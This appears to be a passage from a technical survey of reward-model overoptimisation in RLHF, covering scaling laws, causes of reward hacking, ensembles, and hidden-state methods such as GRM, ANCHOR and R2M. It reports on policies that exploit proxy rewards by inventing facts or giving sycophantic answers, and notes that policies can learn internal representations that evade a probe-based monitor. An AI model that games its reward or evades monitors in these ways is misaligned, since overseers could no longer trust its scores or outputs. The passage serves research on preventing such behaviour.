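ArmoRM has 19 named heads, which may make a score simpler to explain, but only if the heads measure different things. An informal analysis of ArmoRM's scores for 1,600 responses suggests that many don't. Of the 171 pairs of heads, 25 had rank correlations stronger than 0.7. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, safety and honesty at 0.86, and complexity and verbosity at 0.77.

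The heads' weight vectors were nevertheless almost perpendicular. Heads with perpendicular weight vectors can still produce correlated scores, because the correlation also depends on how the hidden states vary. Suppose h has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and two heads have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The covariance of the scores is 9 − 1 = 8 and each score has a variance of 10, so their correlation is 0.8. It is this high because both heads mostly measure the coordinate with the larger variance. Making the weight vectors more distinct wouldn't separate such heads. One would have to change the hidden states or make the heads ignore that coordinate.

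Some correlation is reasonable, since correct answers are usually more helpful. To separate the heads' behavior from correlations in the data, the same analysis used pairs of responses that human raters had scored very differently on one quality and similarly on the others. The verbosity head picked the more verbose response in 95% of the relevant pairs, so its label is accurate. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head picked the more helpful response 67% of the time and the safety head 71%. With about 200 pairs, that difference is too small to show that the safety head measures helpfulness better. But the safety head's accuracy on these pairs does show that a high score from it isn't evidence of safety alone.

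## What happens when a policy is optimised against the score

The experiments so far mostly scored texts that researchers had chosen in advance. When a policy writes the texts and trains on their scores, errors that are rare in a fixed test set can become common in its responses.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true quality of a very large number of responses, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people:

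1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model and treated its score as true quality.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score.
3. On 90,000 of these pairs, they trained smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each with a scalar head.
4. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N selection or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded both scores.

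They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the optimised policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its original one, and its unit is the nat. For best-of-N, they used the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

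best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are positive and differ between the two methods. In both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/2β, with height α²/4β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples, and the gain is 1.25. If β were 0.4, the peak would come after only about 12 samples, with a gain of 0.625, and continuing to 1,400 samples would reduce the gain to zero.

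Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right close to the starting policy. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, which makes d a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

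Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the peak's position depends more on the reward model than on the policy, although the experiments covered only two policy sizes.

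The gold model had the same kind of architecture and head as the proxies, so any error they shared would have counted as true quality. The experiment may therefore understate how far scores depart from what people want.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. These methods have no reward head, so the head can't be the only cause of overoptimisation. Generative reward models can also be overoptimised. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that generative models which reason before giving a verdict do better on validation tests, but this advantage often shrinks or reverses once a policy trains against them.

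Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest achievable gold gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. They had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained Qwen3 models with scalar heads on them. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%, so the gain grows slowly as more data of the same kind is collected.

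The fit is more convincing than the derivation. Aouad and colleagues' theory treats each response's quality as independent, so a comparison provides information only about the two responses compared. A reward head instead generalises from one text to another through h. The experiment's test prompts did not appear in training, so a model that couldn't generalise would have gained nothing on them.

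The gold score doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters under a KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. But the gold score had levelled off and was never more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute the plateau to the penalty. This fits the earlier finding that a KL penalty works like stopping training early.

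The policies learned different behaviour depending on the proxy. The team used two proxies, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.2, that were both 79.8% accurate on new pairs. They then asked the trained policies ordinary factual questions and questions about nonexistent studies, laws and companies.

| Policy | Proxy | Proxy gain without gold gain | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
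|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen-based proxy gives high scores to confident, detailed answers, and policies trained against it invent facts. The Llama-based proxy gives high scores to answers that look diligent, and policies trained against it explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Two reward models can therefore be equally accurate on held-out pairs and still affect a policy differently. The backbone may not be the only reason for the difference. To match the proxies' accuracy, the Qwen-based one was trained on only 3,000 pairs, far fewer than the Llama-based one.

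More training data reduced the problem. In best-of-64 selection, the average share of the proxy gain that was not matched by a gold gain fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### High scores and unfamiliar hidden states

For a linear head, a high score means a large w·h. Best-of-N selects responses that the starting policy could already write but very rarely does. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 responses averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, a level that only about one response in 1,700 reaches. Preference data often contains just two responses per prompt, so it provides little evidence about responses this unusual.

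Reinforcement learning can go further because each update makes high-scoring features more likely, and after many updates the policy can combine features that never occurred together in the starting policy's responses. The hidden states of its texts then move further along w than those of the training texts. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only training texts, so it doesn't test whether higher scores in this region mean better quality, and a linear head simply extends the trend it learned from those texts. The final normalisation limits the size of h, but h can still point much more closely along w than it did for any training text.

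Suppose that true quality is L − L²/4, where L is a feature such as length that lies between 0 and 1 in all the training texts. Quality rises throughout this range, so a head with the score 0.75L ranks every training pair correctly. Quality peaks at 1 when L = 2, where the score is 1.5, and falls back to 0 when L = 4, where the score is 3. A policy that keeps increasing the score will therefore go past the best response and reach one no better than an empty answer.

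### Three causes of overoptimisation

At least three different faults can make the score rise without quality.

- A spurious feature has weight in w, as length did in the two-feature example. A different w on the same hidden states would solve this.
- The representation merges good and bad texts. If a correct proof and a subtly wrong one have the same h, no head can tell them apart. The score then doesn't favour the wrong proof, but it doesn't stop the policy from drifting towards it either, if wrong proofs are easier to write.
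- The head extrapolates. It ranks familiar texts well, but the relation between h and quality changes beyond them, as in the example above. Correcting this takes labels on the new kind of text, and possibly a head that isn't linear.

All three causes can make the gold score rise and then fall, so the curves don't show which one is responsible. The fall does rule out simple noise as the whole explanation. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1. Each extra point of proxy score then brings an average of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 points of quality. Such noise makes the gain smaller than expected but never makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation, though they didn't test this separately.

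Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They modelled which tokens could follow each other in the reward model's training data, and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this model ruled out. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons with supported responses, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58.10% of those with unsupported responses. The share of unsupported responses grew during reinforcement learning, so the policy increasingly produced the unfamiliar texts where the proxy's errors are concentrated. But a spurious feature could lead to the same result if it tracks quality in familiar texts but not in unfamiliar ones.

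Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether the old labels contain information that the reward model hasn't used. A model that can't fit people's preferences exactly will fit them better on some texts than others, and ordinary training favours the starting policy's texts. They periodically retrained the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy was more likely to produce. On a summarisation task, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6% with no new labels.

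Most of this gain probably comes from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. Without any further smoothing, a pair that had become a million times more likely would count only 1.4% more. If the remaining 4 points are real, some of the error came from how the model fitted its data rather than from missing information. But the whole reward model was retrained, not just its head, so the result doesn't show whether the error was in w or h.

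Sycophancy may be a case of merged texts. In Wang and colleagues' tests, responses that adopted a user's wrong suggestion got about the same proxy score as other responses, but their gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training hardly changed how often the policies adopted such suggestions, as expected if the score neither rewards nor penalises the behaviour. But the same would happen if h represented correctness and w lay at right angles to that direction.

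A cleaner test would be to label the optimised policy's texts, freeze the reward model's backbone and fit a new head. If the new head ranked these texts well, the representation still distinguished them. If it ranked them badly even with plenty of labels, w was not the main problem. Comparing familiar texts in which a suspected feature does not match quality would then distinguish a spurious feature from extrapolation. The projection experiments described earlier are similar to this comparison, and they show that spurious features affect the scores of several trained heads.

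### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

Optimisation also changes the policy's own hidden states. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured how much each layer shrinks them. They define the energy of a vector as its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, and the energy loss of layer ℓ as

ΔE_ℓ = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

If a layer receives (3, −2, 1) and returns (2, −1, 1), the energy falls from 6 to 4, a loss of 2. The energy loss for a response is the average over its tokens.

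Energy loss in the final layer rose in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B as they were trained with PPO on dialogue and summarisation, mostly because the norm of that layer's output fell. It increased more in responses that GPT-4 judged to exploit the reward model, for example through repetition or excessive caution, than in other responses. People agreed with more than 95% of GPT-4's judgements. Earlier layers sometimes showed similar trends, but these varied between models and datasets.

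Penalising the change in final-layer energy loss improved the policies. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred Llama 3 trained with this penalty in 68% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, and preferred ordinary PPO in 12%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, the figures were 51% and 20%. Energy loss is therefore a useful warning sign, at least for these models.

The theory behind it is much weaker. Miao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the mutual information I between prompt and response, which measures how strongly the response depends on the prompt:

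I ≤ E[(ΔE + a)²] / 2σ² + log √(2πσ²)

Here σ is a positive constant, and a is the layer's average output norm minus its average input norm, which is the negative of the average energy loss. The expectation is therefore the variance of the energy loss, so raising the energy loss by the same amount for every prompt would leave the limit unchanged. The team's measurements show that responses with very high energy loss depend less on the prompt, but the theorem doesn't explain why. These results also don't help distinguish the three causes, because they concern the policy's final layer and not the hidden state that the reward head receives.

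Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also examined the policy's hidden states in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Pairs of responses with the same preference label had more similar states than pairs with different labels, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. Responses with more similar deep-layer states also tended to have closer reward scores. The policy's later layers thus contain information related to the reward, though this similarity could come from style as well as quality.

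### Ensembles that share a backbone

If different reward models make different errors, averaging several of them should make the score harder to exploit. But this works poorly if the models share a backbone. With a frozen backbone and five linear heads, the average score is

(w₁·h + w₂·h + … + w₅·h) / 5 = w̄·h

where w̄ is the average of the five weight vectors. The ensemble is just another linear head on the same hidden state. If that state merges two texts, all five heads give them equal scores, and so does any combination of the heads, including their median or minimum. Training the backbones separately lets them diverge, but they still start from the same representation.

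In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point for the preference tasks. Yet when choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. When one model selected the best of N responses, models from the same pretraining run rated its choices higher than models from other runs did, because they shared some of its errors.

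Ensembles worked better when their reward models came from different pretraining runs. For the largest models on the summarisation task, the selected responses beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with five reward models from separate pretraining runs, 87.3% with five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

Reward models in an ensemble still shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. After reinforcement learning on a helpfulness task, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. The labels therefore didn't favour lists in general, so a simple spurious correlation is an unlikely explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved to texts far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the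 same wrong way. Disagreement within an ensemble is a poor measure of uncertainty in such cases, because the reward models can all make the same error.

Using unrelated backbones isn't a reliable solution either. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of two scores from proxies of different families. Other language models chose its responses over those of the starting policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained against one proxy. Their results also suggest that a reward model need not come from a different family than the policy. Proxies scored their own family's responses about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but a proxy from the policy's own family was no easier to exploit than one from another family.

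### A separate reward model and a probe on the policy

The policy can affect a separate reward model's score only through the text it writes. Training the policy doesn't change the reward model's weights, so the same text always gets the same score. To raise the score, the policy has to write something different, and people can read the result and judge whether it is better.

A probe on the policy's own activations is different because training changes the network that produces the probe's input. Suppose a probe for harmful content outputs w·h, where h is now the policy's hidden state, and a harmful response scores 2. Training could lower the score by making the policy write a harmless response, or by shifting h against w until the same harmful response scores 0. The probe's output would look equally good in both cases. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based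 Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that policies trained with a penalty from such a probe can learn internal representations that evade it.

Training can suffer when the hidden states used to compute a reward change, even if the policy isn't evading the score. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of computing an extra reward term from hidden states. The trained policy won 90.8% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons when the hidden states came from a frozen copy of the model, and 87.1% when they came from the policy itself as it changed during training.

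Some designs fall between the two. Huang and colleagues feed the policy's last-layer states into a separate reward model and keep updating its head so that it adapts as the policy changes. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points compared with the same reinforcement learning algorithm using an ordinary reward model. But the score no longer depends only on the text, so the design loses some of the protection that a fully separate reward model offers.

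## Training methods that constrain the final hidden state

Null-space projection edits a reward model after training and requires a list of suspected features. Developers can also intervene during training, without such a list. They can keep the hidden state close to what pretraining produced, restrict how the head combines features, give the head information from the policy, or lower the score of responses whose hidden states look unfamiliar.

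### Keeping the language-model head

Training a backbone together with a new head can distort its pretrained features. To limit this, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the unembedding matrix that an ordinary reward model discards. In their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), two heads share the same hidden states. The reward head learns from preference pairs, and the language-model head goes on learning to generate text:

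L = (1 − α) L_BT + α L_text

L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss. The team tried three text losses, two of them based on DPO. The simplest worked best overall:

L_text = −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x))

Here π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the language-model head gives to the preferred response, and β is 0.1. If a response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, log π is −200 and L_text is about 20. With α = 0.01, this adds 0.2 to a Bradley-Terry loss that starts at about 0.69.

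Yang and colleagues derive these losses by training a reward model against an adversarial policy that maximises the model's score under a KL penalty. The best such policy has a closed form, and substituting it produces the text losses. But the derivation applies them to the policy implied by the reward model, whereas GRM applies them to a separate head. The derivation motivates GRM's design but doesn't guarantee robustness.

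The text loss directly trains only the hidden states that predict the response's tokens. The last token's hidden state isn't one of them, because no token follows it. If the reward head takes that state as input, the text loss constrains it only indirectly, through the weights that all positions share.

The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection. They tested it on new pairs from the same collection and on two datasets from other sources, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers).

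| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Average of three ordinary models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
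| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 pairs, the model did worse on HHH-Alignment when its backbone was trained than when it was frozen, as the theory of feature distortion predicts, but did equally well either way on MT-Bench. GRM helped most on HHH-Alignment, and it roughly matched or beat an ensemble that takes three times as much training.

GRM's default reward head has two layers, whereas the ordinary models have linear heads, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the text loss. A comparison on RewardBench isolates it by also testing GRM with a linear head. With 400,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone, the ordinary model scored 76.3, GRM with a linear head 79.5, and GRM with the two-layer head 77.6, so the extra layer wasn't responsible for the gain there.

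Yang and colleagues also ran the gold-model experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label 20,000 pairs. In best-of-N selection with up to 405 samples, responses chosen by the 7-billion-parameter GRM gained 1.5 points of gold score on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model's gold score also stopped rising or fell towards the end. In PPO without a KL penalty, the ordinary models' gold scores began to fall early in training, while GRM's rose along with its proxy score. When they reversed a quarter of the training labels, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards.

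This is good evidence that GRM delays overoptimisation. The size of the benefit is less certain because, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model may share errors with the proxies. The gold model and the larger proxies all started from Mistral 7B.

GRM needs no extra data, and with the simplest text loss it also does not need a second model in memory. Training on 40,000 pairs took about 30 GPU-hours for the 2-billion-parameter model and 94 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

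### Anchoring the hidden state to a frozen copy

A more direct way to preserve pretrained features is to penalise the hidden state for moving. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, do this with a method called ANCHOR, which runs each response through both the reward model and a frozen copy of the original language model:

L = L_pref + λ × mean of ‖h_t − h_t^ref‖² / d

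L_pref is the preference loss, h_t and h_t^ref are the two models' hidden states at token t, and d is their dimension. The mean covers all the tokens of a response, including the last, and training adds this penalty for both responses in a pair. The team set λ to 0.0001, which worked best of the three values they tried. It was also the smallest, so a weaker penalty might work better.

The researchers tested ANCHOR on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This stands in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. A teacher with 1 to 2 billion parameters learned from half of a dataset and labelled the other half. A student with 8 billion parameters then learned from those labels. The researchers tested the student on other datasets of the same general kind, with different prompts, response styles and labelling rules.

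The default version anchors the last layer. A second version anchors two layers, halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, and leaves the layers above free to adapt. The table shows the accuracy of students trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset.

| Student | Test data | No anchoring | Middle layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 76.2% | 77.6% |
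| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 54.4% | 57.4% | 61.2% |
| Llama | UltraFeedback | 68.7% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 67.6% | 71.7% | 72.1% |

Across all three sets of runs, the last-layer version did better in eight of nine comparisons, though some of the differences are no larger than the variation between random seeds. These results concern which layer to constrain, not which layer contains the most information about quality.

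The two Llama transfers in the table also improved much more than average. Across all 24 transfers between datasets, last-layer anchoring raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points, but lowered it in seven cases. The two Llama transfers account for nearly half of the total gain, and the team had chosen λ on that same Llama model and dataset. Accuracy on the training datasets' own test sets rose by an average of 1.1 points, so anchoring doesn't seem to help transfer in particular.

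In a follow-up experiment to help separate the effect of the hidden state from that of the head, the team froze the trained Llama students and fitted new linear probes to their hidden states, using correct HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe scored 60.0% for the anchored model and 55.1% for the unanchored model. Since both probes were new, the difference must come from h, not the original w.

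Le and colleagues did not train a policy against these models. In best-of-4 selection on UltraFeedback, anchoring raised the share of prompts where the model picked the best response by an average of 2.2 percentage points. Choosing among four responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats, which is too little to test for overoptimisation. Anchoring increased training time by about 14% and added no computation at inference.

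### Non-negative factors

GRM and ANCHOR preserve what pretraining put into the hidden state, including any information about length. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead restrict what the head can do with it. Their model converts h into 1,024 factors θ, none of which can be negative, and multiplies them by weights Φ that can't be negative either:

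r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄

During training, the factors and weights are random. The network predicts a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive numbers, for each of them and draws a sample. The loss penalises distributions that stray from a prior concentrated near zero:

L = L_BT + η (KL_θ + KL_Φ), with η = 0.00001.

The aim is for each response to activate few factors, and for factors that don't help across the whole dataset to get weights near zero.

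Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so no factor can lower a score. A bad response scores low only by lacking the factors that good responses have. This makes the factors harder to interpret than they appear. GPT-5 described one as needless refusals and poor answers, based on examples such as refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its weight is 0.0302, slightly more than the 0.0289 for a factor described as step-by-step instructions.

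Trained on 40,000 pairs with the same Gemma model as in the GRM experiments, the non-negative model scored 74.2% on Unified-Feedback, 83.6% on HHH-Alignment and 75.2% on MT-Bench, all higher than GRM. But its learning rate was five times that of the baselines. The baseline scores are also identical to those Yang and colleagues reported, so the team may have copied them instead of repeating the training.

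The model scored 72.5 on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for an ordinary reward model. Reducing η to a tenth of its value barely changed the score, to 72.7, which is another reason to doubt that the Bayesian penalty explains the gain. The learning rate or the larger head may account for much of the improvement.

The results on length and format are mixed. Duan and colleagues used the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 for an ordinary reward model to 0.123. It was 0.483 for GRM with a DPO text loss, so preserving pretrained features had almost no effect on length bias.

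Yet the non-negative model's accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, which is still well below chance. Where the right answer was better formatted, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.9%. The gap between the two conditions therefore widened from about 43 to 47 points, though one would expect it to narrow if the model relied less on style. As with the length correction that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested, a lower pooled correlation didn't mean less bias within prompts.

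In best-of-N selection with up to 405 samples, the responses chosen by the non-negative model had higher gold scores than those chosen by an ordinary reward model. The team also trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO. They report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose by 12.15 points for one and 6.57 for the other, but their individual results give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two benchmarks. On one, TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, probably because the policy learned to answer in the expected format, since PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught it so many facts.

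GPT-4.1 preferred the first trained policy in 50% of comparisons and the untrained one in 22%. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the untrained one in 31%. These results show that the reward model is usable, but any reasonable reward model might do as well against an untrained policy.

The method added 8% to the training time of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 1% to that of an 8-billion-parameter one.

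### Reading the policy's current hidden states

ANCHOR ties the reward model to a fixed reference. Huang and colleagues do nearly the opposite with R2M, the design mentioned earlier that feeds a changing policy's last-layer states into a separate reward model. The reward model's own final hidden state, h, serves as the query in an attention block that gathers information from the policy's states at every token. The block's output, ĥ, is then mixed with h:

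h_final = (1 − ω)ĥ + ωh

The weight ω starts near 1 and falls during training, so the score depends more and more on the policy's states. After each policy update, the system updates the attention block and the head but keeps the reward model's backbone frozen.

These updates use no human labels. For each prompt, the system treats the response with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. The loss is

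L = 0.7 L_BT + 0.3 H

where H is the entropy of a softmax over the scores of all responses to the prompt. Huang and colleagues add H to widen the gaps between similar responses. But they standardise the scores first, so multiplying every gap by ten leaves H unchanged. In practice, H favours making one response stand out from the rest.

Labels that come from the model's own scores can't correct a wrong ranking, and if the top response exploits an error, the update reinforces that error. Even so, accuracy on UltraFeedback's human-independent test labels rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% after training alongside a Qwen policy and 78.6% alongside a Llama one. Adding the attention block had lowered accuracy to between 68% and 69% before training.

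Several control experiments show where the benefit comes from. The table gives win rates for Llama 3 8B trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The summarisation results are for a smaller policy.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Further training on UltraFeedback labels | 32.2% | 67.3% |
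| Head updated on its own labels | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M with noise instead of policy states | 26.4% | – |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Updating the head on its own labels helped slightly on dialogue but hurt considerably on summarisation. Adding the policy's states gave much better results on both, which is convincing evidence that those states contain useful information. The dialogue responses also became shorter, so length doesn't explain the higher win rate.

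It is less clear that R2M prevents overoptimisation. Huang and colleagues show that policies trained with R2M moved further from their starting point and received higher rewards, but the reward model also changed during training, so its scores at different times aren't comparable. They also prove a lower upper bound on error for R2M than for an ordinary reward model, but this doesn't imply that R2M's error is lower.

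If both models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the attention block adds only about 34 million weights to the backbone's 8 billion.

### Uncertainty from last-layer embeddings

A method can also leave the reward model's hidden states unchanged and use them to detect unfamiliar responses. AdvPO, a 2024 method, does this with the last-layer embeddings. Huang and colleagues describe it as estimating how closely a new response resembles the preference data and using the resulting uncertainty to guide the policy.

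For a linear head on fixed hidden states, standard regression theory gives a simple formula. Let d_i = h⁺ − h⁻ be the difference between the hidden states in training pair i, and δ the difference between a new response and a reference response. Then

M = κI + Σ d_i d_iᵀ

u(δ) = √(δᵀ M⁻¹ δ)

where I is the identity matrix and κ is a small positive constant. For the Bradley-Terry loss, a more exact version multiplies each pair's term by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the preference. The uncertainty u is low in directions in which many training pairs differed, and high in others. A cautious score is w·δ − c·u(δ), where c sets the strength of the penalty.

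In the earlier two-feature example, suppose there are 100 training pairs, each with a difference of 0.2 in content and 1.0 in length, and κ = 1.

- For a new difference of (0.2, 1.0), the score gap is 1 and u is 0.10.
- For (1.0, −0.2), at right angles to the training data, the gap is 0 and u is 1.02.
- For (0.2, −1.0), the better but shorter response, the gap is −0.92 and u is 0.40.

In the last case, the head's error is more than twice its uncertainty. The formula measures how much data covers a direction, and these pairs cover length thoroughly but don't separate length from quality.

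The penalty may also fail to stop a policy from moving too far in a direction that the training pairs cover well. If the policy moves k times as far along (0.2, 1.0), the score gap is k and u is 0.10k. With c = 1, the cautious score is 0.90k, so it keeps growing as the responses get longer. The penalty works best against movement in directions that the training pairs hardly cover.

Mathematically, u is equivalent to the spread of scores from a very large ensemble of linear heads on the same hidden state. Like any ensemble that shares a backbone, it can't detect when the backbone has given two different texts the same hidden state. The method takes little compute, since M has only about 17 million entries for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and one can invert it once after training.

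### Accuracy gains and later peaks

Most of these results measure accuracy on fixed pairs, which poorly predicts how a reward model behaves under optimisation. Only the GRM and non-negative experiments compare gold scores as optimisation increases, and both stop best-of-N selection at 405 samples, or 5 nats, compared with Gao and colleagues' 60,000 samples. A gold score that is still rising at 5 nats may still peak under stronger optimisation. Win rates for finished policies, as in the R2M experiments, can show that one policy is better than another but not where either would have peaked.

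The reported gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments also differ in their judges, models and data. A Mistral-based gold model scored both GRM and the non-negative model in best-of-N selection, while R2M's dialogue results depend on a language model's preferences. Reward models ranged from 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the ordinary baselines had different training data.

The evidence is strongest for GRM, but a later peak could simply reflect a more accurate reward model, since Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more data also help. The accuracy results suggest that GRM does more than improve ordinary accuracy. GRM trained on 40,000 pairs and an ordinary model trained on 400,000 were almost equally accurate on new Unified-Feedback pairs, at 71.5% and 72.1%, yet GRM was 5 points better on HHH-Alignment. Training policies against two reward models matched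 in this way would show whether constraining the hidden state delays overoptimisation beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. In their policy experiments, Yang and colleagues instead trained both reward models on the same 20,000 pairs.

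## Layer comparisons on frozen language models

If the backbone is frozen, training can't bring information up from lower layers, so the choice of layer limits what a head can learn. Researchers can compare layers with little compute by training a head at every layer of the same model.

### The layer sweep

This comparison, known as a layer sweep, has four steps:

1. Run each labelled text through the frozen model once and store its hidden state at every layer.
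2. Train the same kind of probe at each layer on the same training texts.
3. Choose the layer whose probe does best on a separate set of validation texts.
4. Score that probe once on test texts.

Only the first step, extracting the hidden states, needs the large model. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so saving one hidden state per layer gives 92,160 numbers per text. At two bytes per number, 10,000 texts take about 1.8 GB, and training a linear probe on them is quick.

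A low probe score can mean that a layer lacks the information or holds it in a form the probe can't extract. Even when the score is high, the model itself may not use the information.

### The middle-layer hypothesis

According to the usual hypothesis, early layers process words and grammar, middle layers represent abstract meaning, and the last layers convert that meaning into a prediction of the next token. If so, a judgement such as "this answer is harmful" should be easiest to extract from the middle layers.

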